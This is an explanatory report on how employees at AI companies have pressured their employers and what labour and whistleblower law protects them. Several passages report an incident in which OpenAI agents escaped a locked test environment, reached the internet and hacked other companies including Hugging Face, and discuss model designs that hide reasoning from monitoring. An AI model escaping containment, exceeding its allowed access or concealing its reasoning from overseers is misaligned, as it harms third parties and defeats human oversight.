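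The labour market has changed as well. Laura Nolan, who resigned from Google over Maven, told Fortune that layoffs and cost-cutting had weakened employees' position and that companies now hope AI can replace engineers. This fits ordinary software engineers better than DeepMind's researchers, whose skills are still very scarce. The researchers' difficulty was that few of them credibly threatened to leave before the deal. Turner, Kirsch and Liguori resigned months apart, after the deal was made. Turner suspects that Dean never threatened to leave, because Turner would have expected such a threat to secure at least one binding term in the contract.

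There were also far fewer protesters. Alphabet had about 85,000 employees in early 2018 and about 190,000 at the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from roughly 5% to 0.3%. A DeepMind researcher later told Fortune that there were about a thousand signatures, but even that would be only about 0.5%. Google is partly responsible for the drop. Laura Nolan said that after Maven the company closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and the DeepMind researcher said that some colleagues had never heard of the letter.

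Fear of dismissal probably kept some people from signing. A third of the signatories in April asked to remain anonymous because they feared retaliation, according to The Next Web. But two-thirds gave their names, including senior people, and signing didn't require joining a sit-in. The 2024 firings can explain part of the drop in numbers, but hardly a fall of more than nine-tenths in the share who signed.

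Rivals were willing to take the work in both 2018 and 2026, so their willingness alone cannot explain the different outcomes. Google left in 2018 even though Palantir, Amazon and Microsoft were available. By April 2026, OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, and Google could tell its staff that it was following a consensus. The joint letter in February had tried to prevent this, and might have had a better chance if OpenAI's staff had been able to hold their company back for more than a day.

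Politics changed Google's calculation most. Donald Trump was president in both 2018 and 2026, but his first administration did not punish Google for leaving Maven. In 2026 Google watched the government cancel Anthropic's contracts and try to cut it off from military suppliers. In terms of the earlier worked example, avoiding similar punishment added to the value of the disputed decision, so staff would have had to threaten a much larger loss to change it. The risk of punishment cannot be the whole explanation, since Google had removed its weapons pledge a year before the Anthropic dispute, but it helps explain why Google accepted weaker limits than OpenAI had.

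Refusal is also harder to organise when the same Gemini model has both civilian and military uses. Maven was a separate project, and the nine engineers who would not build the air gap could delay that feature, but no small team at Google can refuse only the military part of the work on Gemini. "Suddenly, the things I've pushed to improve might be used in very different ways," the DeepMind researcher told Fortune. To withhold their work from the Pentagon, staff would have to stop improving Gemini for everyone. Some of DeepMind's London staff began to discuss doing this when they sought union recognition the following week.

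## Can staff without a union move the leaders of an AI company?

In November 2023, OpenAI's staff made the company's board take back a chief executive it had fired four days earlier. They had no union, but they could credibly threaten to leave together, which the Google protesters of 2026 could not. Staff at OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies have since challenged their leaders over political donations, surveillance at work and the speed of AI development, but without making a comparable threat. In some of these disputes, the leaders may have been ready to change course anyway.

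### OpenAI's staff against its board

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on 17 November with almost no explanation. The board ran the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its job was to protect the mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, even at investors' expense. Two days later the directors chose an outsider as the new chief executive.

*Directionally very bad*, from Internal Tech Emails, reprints text messages from a 2026 court case that show how the staff's threat to quit took shape. Altman asked Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, whether the team should send the board a letter. She replied that it wouldn't matter, because the directors didn't "care if everyone quits". Around midnight Altman suggested a petition in which everyone said they would quit and join him. By 1:16 a.m. Murati was checking one of its sentences with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella,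 which said that Microsoft had jobs for all OpenAI employees at the same pay. Nadella confirmed this in the morning, and Murati told staff about the offer privately instead of putting it in the public version of the petition.

The petition soon had nearly 500 signatures, including that of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member who had first sided with the directors against Altman. In the end, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed, according to press reports. On the evening of 21 November, Murati told Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, that Altman would return. Sutskever and two independent directors lost their seats, and only one of the directors who had fired Altman stayed on.

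This episode passes the strict test of influence more clearly than Project Maven, because the directors had already chosen someone else, they reversed themselves within two days, and Altman still runs the company three years later. Hetzner (2023), in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*, concludes that the threat of a brain drain ended the dispute, but gives Nadella much of the credit for making that threat real. The job offer and the petition depended on each other, because Microsoft could hire only people who were willing to leave, and far fewer would have been willing if leaving had meant losing their pay. In terms of the earlier worked example, the expected cost of departures was close to the value of the whole company, but leaving would have cost the staff very little.

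The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. According to press reports at the time, the investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Few buyers would have paid that price while the company's staff were walking out. Loyalty to Altman, anger at the board's silence and the value of their shares all gave employees reasons to sign, so the number of signatures is little evidence of which mattered most.

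Executives also did much of the planning for the revolt. Altman proposed the petition and Murati helped to organise it, though ordinary employees supplied the threat. The result weakened the board, which was supposed to put the mission ahead of profit. Hetzner notes that OpenAI's employees and investors had signed an undertaking that the founding charter "always comes first", even at the expense of their own financial stake. Perhaps the staff believed that Altman served the mission better than the directors did, and the directors had given them little reason to think otherwise. Still, the most successful use of staff power so far removed directors whose job was to be cautious, which should worry people who hope that staff power will make AI companies more cautious.

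### The president's political donations

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, briefly resigned as chairman in protest when the board fired Altman. In 2026, staff were angry at Brockman himself because he had helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development". (A super PAC is a US political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates.) Stan (2026), in *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*, reports that Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave Leading the Future $25 million in 2025. The super PAC said in February that another $25 million would arrive by the end of March.

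That spring OpenAI employees complained to the company's global affairs team about the super PAC and about some of OpenAI's own lobbying. At a tense meeting in May they pressed the team's head, Chris Lehane, to explain how the company was connected to the super PAC, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

OpenAI answered on 1 June with a public statement, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), which its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, previewed to staff. The company said that it had never donated to a super PAC, that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity, and that no outside political group spoke for it. Some employees were pleased. Shantanu Jain, a technical researcher, said staff could now show the statement to people working in Congress.

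Transformer found that the statement left a lot out. Lehane had advised on setting up Leading the Future, and the director of an affiliated group had said in May that OpenAI was one of four organisations funding his project. OpenAI and the super PAC denied that the company had given any money.

The argument continued on Slack, the company's internal messaging system, where Brockman wrote ten days after the public statement that he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had "become so much of a distraction for people here". He added that he and his wife had no plans to donate more "at this time". He never announced this publicly, and it became known only when the New York Times obtained the message in September. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, drew on internal Slack messages and credited employees with the change.

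The order of events only partly supports Lovely. The second $25 million was already overdue when staff confronted Lehane in May, so Brockman may have had doubts before the meeting. He also told an interviewer that month that he disagreed with some of the group's spending. According to Stan, some OpenAI staff pledged a total of over $200,000 in July to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC founded to counter Leading the Future. That was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had given, and it came after Brockman had told staff he was stopping, so it cannot have caused his decision. The Guardrails Alliance credits pressure from inside and outside OpenAI, though it has an interest in claiming a victory.

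The best evidence for staff influence is Brockman's own message. He wrote it for colleagues, did not publish it, and said the effect on them troubled him. Staff pressure probably helped persuade him to cancel a payment that was already late. But this was a personal donation, and losing it did not cripple the super PAC, which had received $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. In October the super PAC was still spending millions on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

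Staff may have achieved more in Illinois, where OpenAI had supported a proposal to shield AI companies from liability. After employees said they were disappointed, the company dropped its support and endorsed a much stronger bill, SB 315, which passed. This changed OpenAI's own position on binding rules, so it mattered more than one executive's donation. But the evidence that staff caused it is weaker, because Transformer shows only that the change followed the complaints. Lehane also had outside critics to satisfy, and he may have decided that a reputation for opposing all regulation was hurting the company in other states.

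### Recording work at Meta

Meta's staff had a more personal grievance in April 2026, when the company introduced the Model Capability Initiative, software that recorded their keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks. Meta wanted examples of people using computers so that it could build AI agents to do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, told a company meeting that AI models learn by "watching really smart people do things", according to Engadget's *Meta will reportedly let employees take 30-minute breaks from its tracking program*. He said Meta's employees were on average much more intelligent than the people it could otherwise get to do such tasks, and promised not to use the recordings to judge their performance.

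Many employees were not reassured. Meta laid off 8,000 people in May, about a tenth of its workforce, and some who remained feared they were training their replacements. On 12 May, staff put up flyers in at least five US offices asking colleagues to sign a petition against the recording. More than 1,600 signed (Bansal, 2026, *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*). That was only about 2% of the workforce, but the unhappiness was more widespread. Nearly 20,000 employees viewed an internal post about AI and workplace monitoring (People Matters, *Meta adds 30-minute pause option to employee tracking programme after backlash*).

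In early June a vice president, Stephane Kasriel, told staff in a memo that they could pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* quotes the memo, which said "we have heard your concerns" about personal data, battery life and control over when the software ran. Engadget reports that the new opt-outs were for people who had slow internet connections at home, handled sensitive material, or often worked away from a power socket, while Entrepreneur presents them as a way out for anyone who objected. Most of the workforce still had to take part.

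Staff clearly caused this concession. The memo addressed their complaints one by one, and nobody outside the company seems to have demanded a 30-minute pause. But the concession was very small, and Meta kept the part of the programme it cared about, the supply of training data.

Later that month Meta stopped the recording altogether. The News International's *Meta pauses employee activity monitoring after 'high-priority security' incident* (2026) gives data security as the reason. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) also mentions the protests, and says an internal leak had exposed the collected information across the company. Business Standard still described the programme as suspended in mid-September.

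Meta let the recording continue for weeks after the petition and ended it only after the leak, so the leak was almost certainly the main reason it stopped. But the petitioners had warned about data security, which probably made the leak harder for managers to dismiss.

The Meta staff could hardly withhold training data from the company, because the software ran in the background and collected it as they did their jobs. Refusing would have meant not using a computer at all. One worker in London concluded that the choice was to quit or organise, and started recruiting colleagues to a union.

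### The letter on the pace of AI

Recording staff was one way to speed up the development of AI agents, but a much larger group of employees worried that development was already too fast. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A week later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

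The statement says that AI companies may be close to automating their own research, and that AI could then improve faster than people can understand or control it. No company or country wants to slow down alone, because its competitors would overtake it. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

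That restraint helped them collect signatures. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, praised the wording because people could sign without agreeing on how great the danger was or whether it was time to act. Danny Sawyer, a researcher at Google, signed even though he thought a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming acceleration to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. Nate Soares, who heads a research institute that considers advanced AI likely to kill everyone, complained that the statement was too mild. The Decoder reports that two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise it. By 2 August it had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison.

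### Who signed

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the public list from the first day, records 1,134 signatories. Anthropic had 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Mowshowitz quotes a slightly later count that compares the signatures with the number of people who named each company as their employer on LinkedIn. It gives 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind. The figure for OpenAI is probably too low. LinkedIn showed 10,473 people there, more than twice the roughly 4,500 on a published organisation chart from the same month. With the smaller number, nearly 8% of OpenAI's staff had signed.

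Most of the signatories who gave a job title were researchers and engineers. Many worked on safety, but others were building the models and products. These included Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool, and Nicholas Joseph, who leads the first and largest stage of training the company's models. The list also includes some product managers and at least one lawyer.

Few people who signed the letter listed commercial or support jobs. Nine gave a job in sales, three were recruiters and one managed user operations, although sales made up nearly a third of the jobs Anthropic advertised in March. More such staff may have signed, since many people gave no title and 267 were anonymous. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that the letter circulated mainly among technical staff or appealed mainly to them.

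Several of the most senior people in the industry signed too, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Their support must have made signing feel safer. Nearly a quarter of the signatories still withheld their names, compared with a third of those who signed Google's April letter against classified military work.

### Had the leaders already agreed?

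Most of the leaders had already taken similar positions before the letter. Anthropic called for a way to coordinate a global pause on 4 June, almost eight weeks earlier. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed an international body to set standards for AI, and Altman had backed the idea. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman also said that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, and that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's language. This suggests that OpenAI did not see the letter as a petition against the company.

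OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter the day it appeared. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, Metz and Ghaffary report in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*. Meta declined to comment, according to Gold in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

Zuckerberg is the most useful case because he disagreed with the letter. He posted on the same day that warnings of an AI apocalypse and calls for centralised control were the greater danger, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *OpenAI、Anthropic超1100名员工联名，要求AI刹车* (2026). Dozens of his employees, including his chief scientist, had signed the letter, but there is no sign that they changed his mind. The leaders who supported it had already said similar things.

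The hacking incident seems to have moved Altman more than the letter did. He called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. OpenAI's agents had caused that pause by accident.

Huxiu also reports a less flattering explanation for the companies' support, that leading developers want regulation to hold back competitors. Even if they also believe the warnings, this motive would give them a reason to support the letter that has nothing to do with pleasing their staff.

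The employees may still have achieved something by showing each other, and the government, how many of them were worried. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because the letter would help establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. An executive who privately favours a slowdown risks less by saying so once rivals' chief scientists have said it in public. The letter suited that purpose well, though it put no pressure on any employer.

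### Coxon's resignation and what followed

Jacob Coxon, one of the Anthropic employees who signed the July letter, resigned in September with a public warning about AI. His former colleagues wrote in a group chat that he had only made public what they had all been saying. Staff at several companies then urged their top executives to pause development until better safeguards existed, according to a New York Times report based on interviews with a dozen employees and republished by The Irish Times. This went further than the July letter because these employees wanted their own companies to act immediately.

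That week Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Four days after Coxon's resignation, Amodei published an essay saying "we must slow the pace" at which AI models improve. Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed, and Hassabis also agreed.

Anthropic's position had changed noticeably since June, when it said only that the option to slow down would be good for the world. Coxon probably affected the timing, since the 3,800-word essay is unlikely to have appeared in the same week as his embarrassing resignation by coincidence. It is less clear whether he or his colleagues changed Amodei's beliefs, because the essay also followed the hacking incident, a surge of public concern and calls from both parties in Congress for investigations. Coxon's statements caused much of that public concern, so he may have influenced Amodei mainly through people outside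 the company.

The companies have since done more to support regulation than to slow down. In the week Coxon resigned, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). By late October, Brockman and five other technology executives had signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Reuters reports that they promised to work with independent auditors and to ensure that their AI tools do not hack into other systems. Those promises directly address the summer's incidents, but they do not limit how fast the companies can train more capable models. Mowshowitz saw no sign in Anthropic's October stock-market filing that the company would slow down alone.

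Executives have some good reasons for not acting alone. Chinese developers have produced competitive models, and people familiar with the discussions told The New York Times that American companies feared breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to pause. The signatories had accepted much of this argument in July by asking the government to act, so their letter gave them little basis for criticizing an employer that praised it and continued as before.

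Staff could apply much more pressure by refusing to work. OpenAI's staff succeeded in 2023 because about nine in ten of them threatened to leave and had somewhere to go. In July about one in ten of Anthropic's staff signed, the highest share at any company, and they risked very little. Even a minority of that size could slow a company down if it included enough of the people who train its models, and Joseph's signature shows that the concern has reached them. But staff who refused to work would give up a lot of money just before a stock-market listing, and a rival that kept going might gain most from their refusal.

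## Can staff be fired for objecting to what their employer builds?

Staff who refuse work or criticise a release risk their jobs. In most of the United States, an employer can dismiss people for any reason the law does not forbid, which generally includes disagreeing with the company's products. An objector therefore needs a specific legal protection. Labour law protects workers who act together over their working conditions, and whistleblower law protects people who report certain dangers or crimes to certain authorities. Both leave out much of what AI staff have protested about.

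### Acting together over working conditions

Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act gives employees the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection". Two employees are enough, and they do not need a union. If an employer fires them for acting together in this way, the National Labor Relations Board can order the company to rehire them and pay their lost wages.

The hard part is deciding which causes count. In 1974 a union at Eastex, a Texas paper company, wanted to hand out a newsletter at the plant. One part urged workers to oppose adding to the state constitution a law that weakened unions. Another criticised the president's veto of a higher minimum wage, although Eastex's workers already earned more than that. The company refused to allow this because it saw no connection between those parts and its dealings with the union.

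In *Eastex, Inc. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1978), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for the workers. It held that employees can support workers at other companies and appeal to legislators, even about matters their own employer does not control, as long as the issue concerns them as employees. The Court accepted that some causes would be too political or too remote from work to qualify, and left the Board to decide which ones case by case. It also suggested that a cause might justify a leaflet but not economic pressure on the employer.

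On this reading, section 7 would probably protect AI staff who lobbied Congress for stronger whistleblower rights. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that favours organising at AI companies, argues that many other safety issues are also workplace issues. Its examples include the staffing of safety teams and the automation of AI research, which threatens researchers' jobs. The July letter on the pace of AI was about automated research, so its signatories might have had a case, even though they stressed the danger to everyone. The blog concedes that predicting that AI will destroy the world would probably not count, because the disaster would have to damage working conditions more than it damaged everything else.

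### Attacking the employer's product

Workers with a genuine workplace dispute can still lose their protection because of how they pursue it. In 1949, technicians at a broadcaster in Charlotte, North Carolina, were picketing over whether an arbitrator should review dismissals. Some of them then distributed 5,000 handbills in which they asked whether Charlotte was "a second-class city" and complained that the company's new television station showed only old films and lacked the equipment to cover local baseball. They did not mention the union or the dispute, and they signed the handbills only as technicians.

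The company fired ten people. The Board ordered it to reinstate one, who had not taken part. In *Labor Board v. Electrical Workers* (1953), usually known as *Jefferson Standard*, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the other nine, calling disloyalty the most elemental cause for firing someone. The technicians had attacked the product while speaking as experts on behalf of the public, and had hidden what they wanted for themselves. The Court ruled against them even though they had not deliberately misstated the facts and had picketed in their own time.

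An AI researcher who warns the public about a model does much the same thing. Speaking as a disinterested expert makes the warning more persuasive but weakens the researcher's legal position.

Workers may lose protection even if they mention the labour dispute. In 2011 workers at a chain of Jimmy John's sandwich shops put up posters asking for paid sick leave and implying that sandwiches made by sick staff could make customers ill. The owner fired six of them. The Board ruled for the workers, but in 2017 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for the company because the posters were likely to do it serious harm. *MikLin Enterprises, Inc. v. NLRB* (2018), a comment in the Harvard Law Review, argues that the court misread *Jefferson Standard* and points out that its test removes protection from the tactics that give workers leverage. Other appeals courts, including the one in Washington,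 D.C., have put more weight on whether workers connect their criticism to a labour dispute.

### Who counts as an employee

The Act does not treat supervisors as employees, so section 7 does not protect them. A supervisor is someone who can use their own judgement to hire, fire, promote, discipline, assign or direct other employees, or whose recommendations on these matters carry real weight. The Supreme Court has also excluded managers, meaning people who shape the company's policies and have discretion in carrying them out, even if nobody reports to them.

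Protection depends more on what people do than on their job title. A product manager who coordinates engineers but cannot reward or discipline them may be protected, while a senior engineer who runs a team may not be. Directing fifty AI agents does not make someone a supervisor, because the agents are not employees.

These exclusions leave many of the people whose objections would carry the most weight without protection. The directors and vice presidents who signed Google's April letter against classified military work almost certainly had none under section 7. Earlier in 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Even if the accusation was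 false, she would have had little chance of a successful section 7 claim because she was an executive.

### Ten engineers object to a release

Suppose ten engineers at a California AI developer, none of them supervisors, publish a signed letter a week before a new model comes out.

In the first version, they write that the model gives dangerous help with weapons and that nobody should use it until outsiders have tested it. They are acting together, but they criticise the product as experts on behalf of the public and seek nothing for themselves as employees. The company could probably fire all ten without breaking federal labour law, even if everything they wrote was true.

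In the second version, the same ten engineers write that the company has cut the testing team from twelve people to seven, and that those who remain are working 70 hours a week. They ask for five more testers and a later release date so that the team can do its job in normal hours. Although the engineers are still asking for a delay, section 7 would probably protect this letter because it is about staffing and workload.

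The engineers might well want to add to the letter that exhausted testers are missing faults that could hurt users, which would connect the two complaints much as the sandwich workers' posters did. The Board's traditional test would probably still protect the letter, unless the engineers were malicious or reckless about the truth, but the Eighth Circuit might not protect it. That court's rulings do not bind courts in California, but a careful lawyer would still advise the engineers to keep the dispute over hours prominent and criticise the model as little as possible. Section 7 would not normally protect them if they published trade secrets to prove their point.

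The safer letter is also easier for the company to satisfy without acting on the engineers' safety concerns. The company could improve their working conditions by bringing in five contractors and paying for the overtime, and still release the model on the planned date.

### The labour board and Google

In December 2020, lawyers for the US National Labor Relations Board accused Google of illegally firing two engineers, Laurence Berland and Kathryn Spiers, in 2019. Both had objected to Google's hiring of a consultancy known for opposing unions, an issue much closer to working conditions than a customer's use of AI is.

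The people Google fired after the Nimbus sit-ins in April 2024 had a harder case. They filed a charge with the Board that spring, but the Board does not appear to have ruled on it. Their main demand concerned a customer, although they had also complained about the treatment of Palestinian, Arab and Muslim colleagues, which is a workplace issue. The sit-ins also weakened their case, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1939 that employers can fire strikers who occupy the workplace.

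Even a strong case can take years to resolve. For most of 2025, the Board had too few members to issue decisions, and the sandwich workers waited more than six years to learn they had lost. An AI company would release many more models in that time. Workers who win usually get their jobs back with back pay, but the Board cannot order a company to recall a product.

### Reporting a danger to the authorities

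Whistleblower law better fits the first version of the engineers' letter, because it deals with harm to the public. But it protects only certain people, and usually only if they report to the right place.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) forbids AI developers to retaliate against a "covered employee" who reports a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, such as an incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. It also protects covered employees who report that a developer has broken the law's transparency rules. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes most safety researchers and probably some security engineers. It leaves out most product, sales and support staff, even if one of them is the first to learn that a customer is planning something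 dangerous.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025), the company must give the person who reported a concern monthly updates and send its directors quarterly summaries. It must also notify all employees of their rights under the law, including the many employees whom the protection does not cover.

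SB 53 covers reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company who can deal with the problem. It does not cover a public letter or a conversation with a journalist. Staff outside the safety teams can still rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers all employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal. The gap in their protection is therefore widest when a release is dangerous but legal. Some of these limits will apply to a former xAI engineer who sued the company in California in June 2026. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* reports his claim that xAI dismissed him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok.

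A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it would protect employees and contractors whatever their job. As introduced, it covers reports that a company has failed to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI, even if the company has broken no law. Stock-market listings will also help a little, because federal law already protects staff at listed companies who report that their employer has misled investors.

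British law is broader than SB 53 because it covers workers in any job. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that what they disclose is in the public interest and tends to show a failure such as a crime or a danger to health and safety. Disclosures to the press can be protected, but under stricter conditions than disclosures to the employer. The law protects disclosures of information, not opinions. A DeepMind engineer who revealed that a system had put people's lives at risk might be protected, but one who only said that military AI was wrong probably would not.

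### Contracts that forbid criticism

Some developers have also used contracts to keep people quiet after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to disparage it, and its paperwork let it cancel the vested shares of those who refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left that April, said he gave up equity so he could criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. After the press revealed the terms, Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken anyone's vested shares. The company then released most former staff from the promise.

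DeepMind staff signed documents containing the lifelong ban when they joined, but some of its British staff seem not to have noticed it. They checked their contracts only after Sofia Liguori described the ban to the BBC on 21 October 2026. According to Steinhorn, Liguori found no other frontier developer with such a restrictive clause.

On the same day, Andreas Kirsch, who had also resigned over Google's military work, posted the clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024 and said it made no exception for whistleblowing. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* notes that British law voids any contract term to the extent that it prevents a protected disclosure, so Google could not have enforced the clause against a genuine whistleblower. But people unsure of the law may obey the clause anyway. One employee said that if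 the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

Dozens of staff discussed the clause on an internal messaging platform, and some posted an emoji reading "1984". On 30 October, Google promised not to enforce the clause against former staff. A few days later, the company said new contracts would no longer restrict criticism after someone leaves, but this did not change existing ones. Staff told The Washington Post that Google should remove the clause from those too, according to NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*.

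Kirsch says he raised the clause in a formal disclosure in September and nothing changed, but Google gave way nine days after he and Liguori went public. Staff still at Google could use the publicity to press for changes without breaking the ban themselves.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In early October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers who had raised concerns about new model designs. Many current models write out their reasoning as they work, which people can check for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni had written a proposal for AI companies to avoid designs that would hide this reasoning. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the nonprofit that investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face.

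The dismissals followed a leak. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's latest model used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI's security staff then asked the three to unlock their personal phones. They found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher whom OpenAI suspected of leaking. A week later, the article says, the company called all three into separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

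OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke "clear policies on handling sensitive information". Its statement, reprinted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. The company said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

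The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he added, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and had removed company secrets from it first. OpenAI told Wang she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that when she opened a sensitive message by mistake, she reported it immediately.

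Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who commented believed the researchers. Astral Codex Ten suggests that OpenAI was probably angry about the leak and fired people close to the problem. The researchers' account is much more specific than the company's, which makes it easier to believe. But employers often keep the details of a dismissal private, and OpenAI may have evidence it has not published. The company may also really have been looking for a leaker and suspected the three because they spent so much time with outside safety groups.

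Section 7 would probably not help the researchers much, because they were arguing about the design of models, not their working conditions. As safety researchers, they probably count as covered employees under SB 53, so they might have a claim if OpenAI fired them for warning executives about a catastrophic risk. SB 53 would not help if OpenAI fired them for how they talked to Greenblatt or METR, because neither is one of the authorities it lists.

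In a letter about the case on 29 October, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns or talking to safety groups. They noted that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the Hugging Face hack, and that executives had replied that testing had to move fast.

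Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. He has an interest in saying so. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is accurate, because the company has not explained which conduct was unacceptable. In Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, Wang warns that staff who work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". The risk is greater for a product manager or an infrastructure engineer, who could not say that talking to auditors was part of the job.

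Clearer rules would reduce that fear. In October, Anthropic agreed to give METR's staff access similar to its own employees', and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories, such as model designs. OpenAI has since let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, assess its safety systems, though METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

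OpenAI fired three well-known researchers, which shows that scarcity does not protect people who can be singled out. Astral Codex Ten argues that top AI researchers hardly need legal protection, but its reason is that no company would want to fire dozens of them at once.

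## What can a union make an AI company negotiate or strike over?

Most American union contracts allow dismissal only for good cause, so a union contract at OpenAI would probably have required the company to justify to an arbitrator its firing of three safety researchers. A union is in a much weaker position if it wants to negotiate over the models themselves, because employers in the United States and Britain must negotiate with a recognised union over working conditions, but seldom over what they make or whom they sell it to.

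### What a US employer has to bargain over

US labour law requires an employer to bargain in good faith with a recognised union over "wages, hours, and other terms and conditions of employment". Lawyers call these mandatory subjects. The employer cannot change them before negotiating with the union, but neither side has to give in. If the talks reach a genuine deadlock, the employer can usually impose its final offer. Any other lawful topic is a permissive subject, which either side may raise and the other may refuse to discuss.

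This distinction comes from a 1958 case against Borg-Warner, a manufacturer that would not sign a contract unless its employees could vote on its last offer before any strike. The Supreme Court ruled that such votes were an internal union matter, so the company could not make them a condition of signing. The same rule applies to unions, so a union may propose an ethics board but breaks the law if it refuses to sign a pay deal until the company creates one. If the company agrees to the board, that clause is as enforceable as any other.

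Some cost-cutting decisions are mandatory subjects of bargaining. In 1959 Fibreboard told its maintenance workers' union that a contractor would take over their jobs when their agreement expired four days later. The contractor had promised savings from a smaller workforce, lower benefits and less overtime. The US Supreme Court held in *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1964) that the company should have bargained first, because it was merely replacing its employees with others who would do the same work under similar conditions. Fibreboard had to give the workers their jobs back, with back pay. An AI developer with a recognised union would similarly have to negotiate before outsourcing its support desk.

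In *Fibreboard Paper Products Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board*, three justices agreed with the result, but Stewart wrote for them that the majority's opinion had implications of "disturbing breadth". He thought employers had no duty to bargain over decisions about investing capital or the basic scope of a business, even if people lost their jobs as a result.

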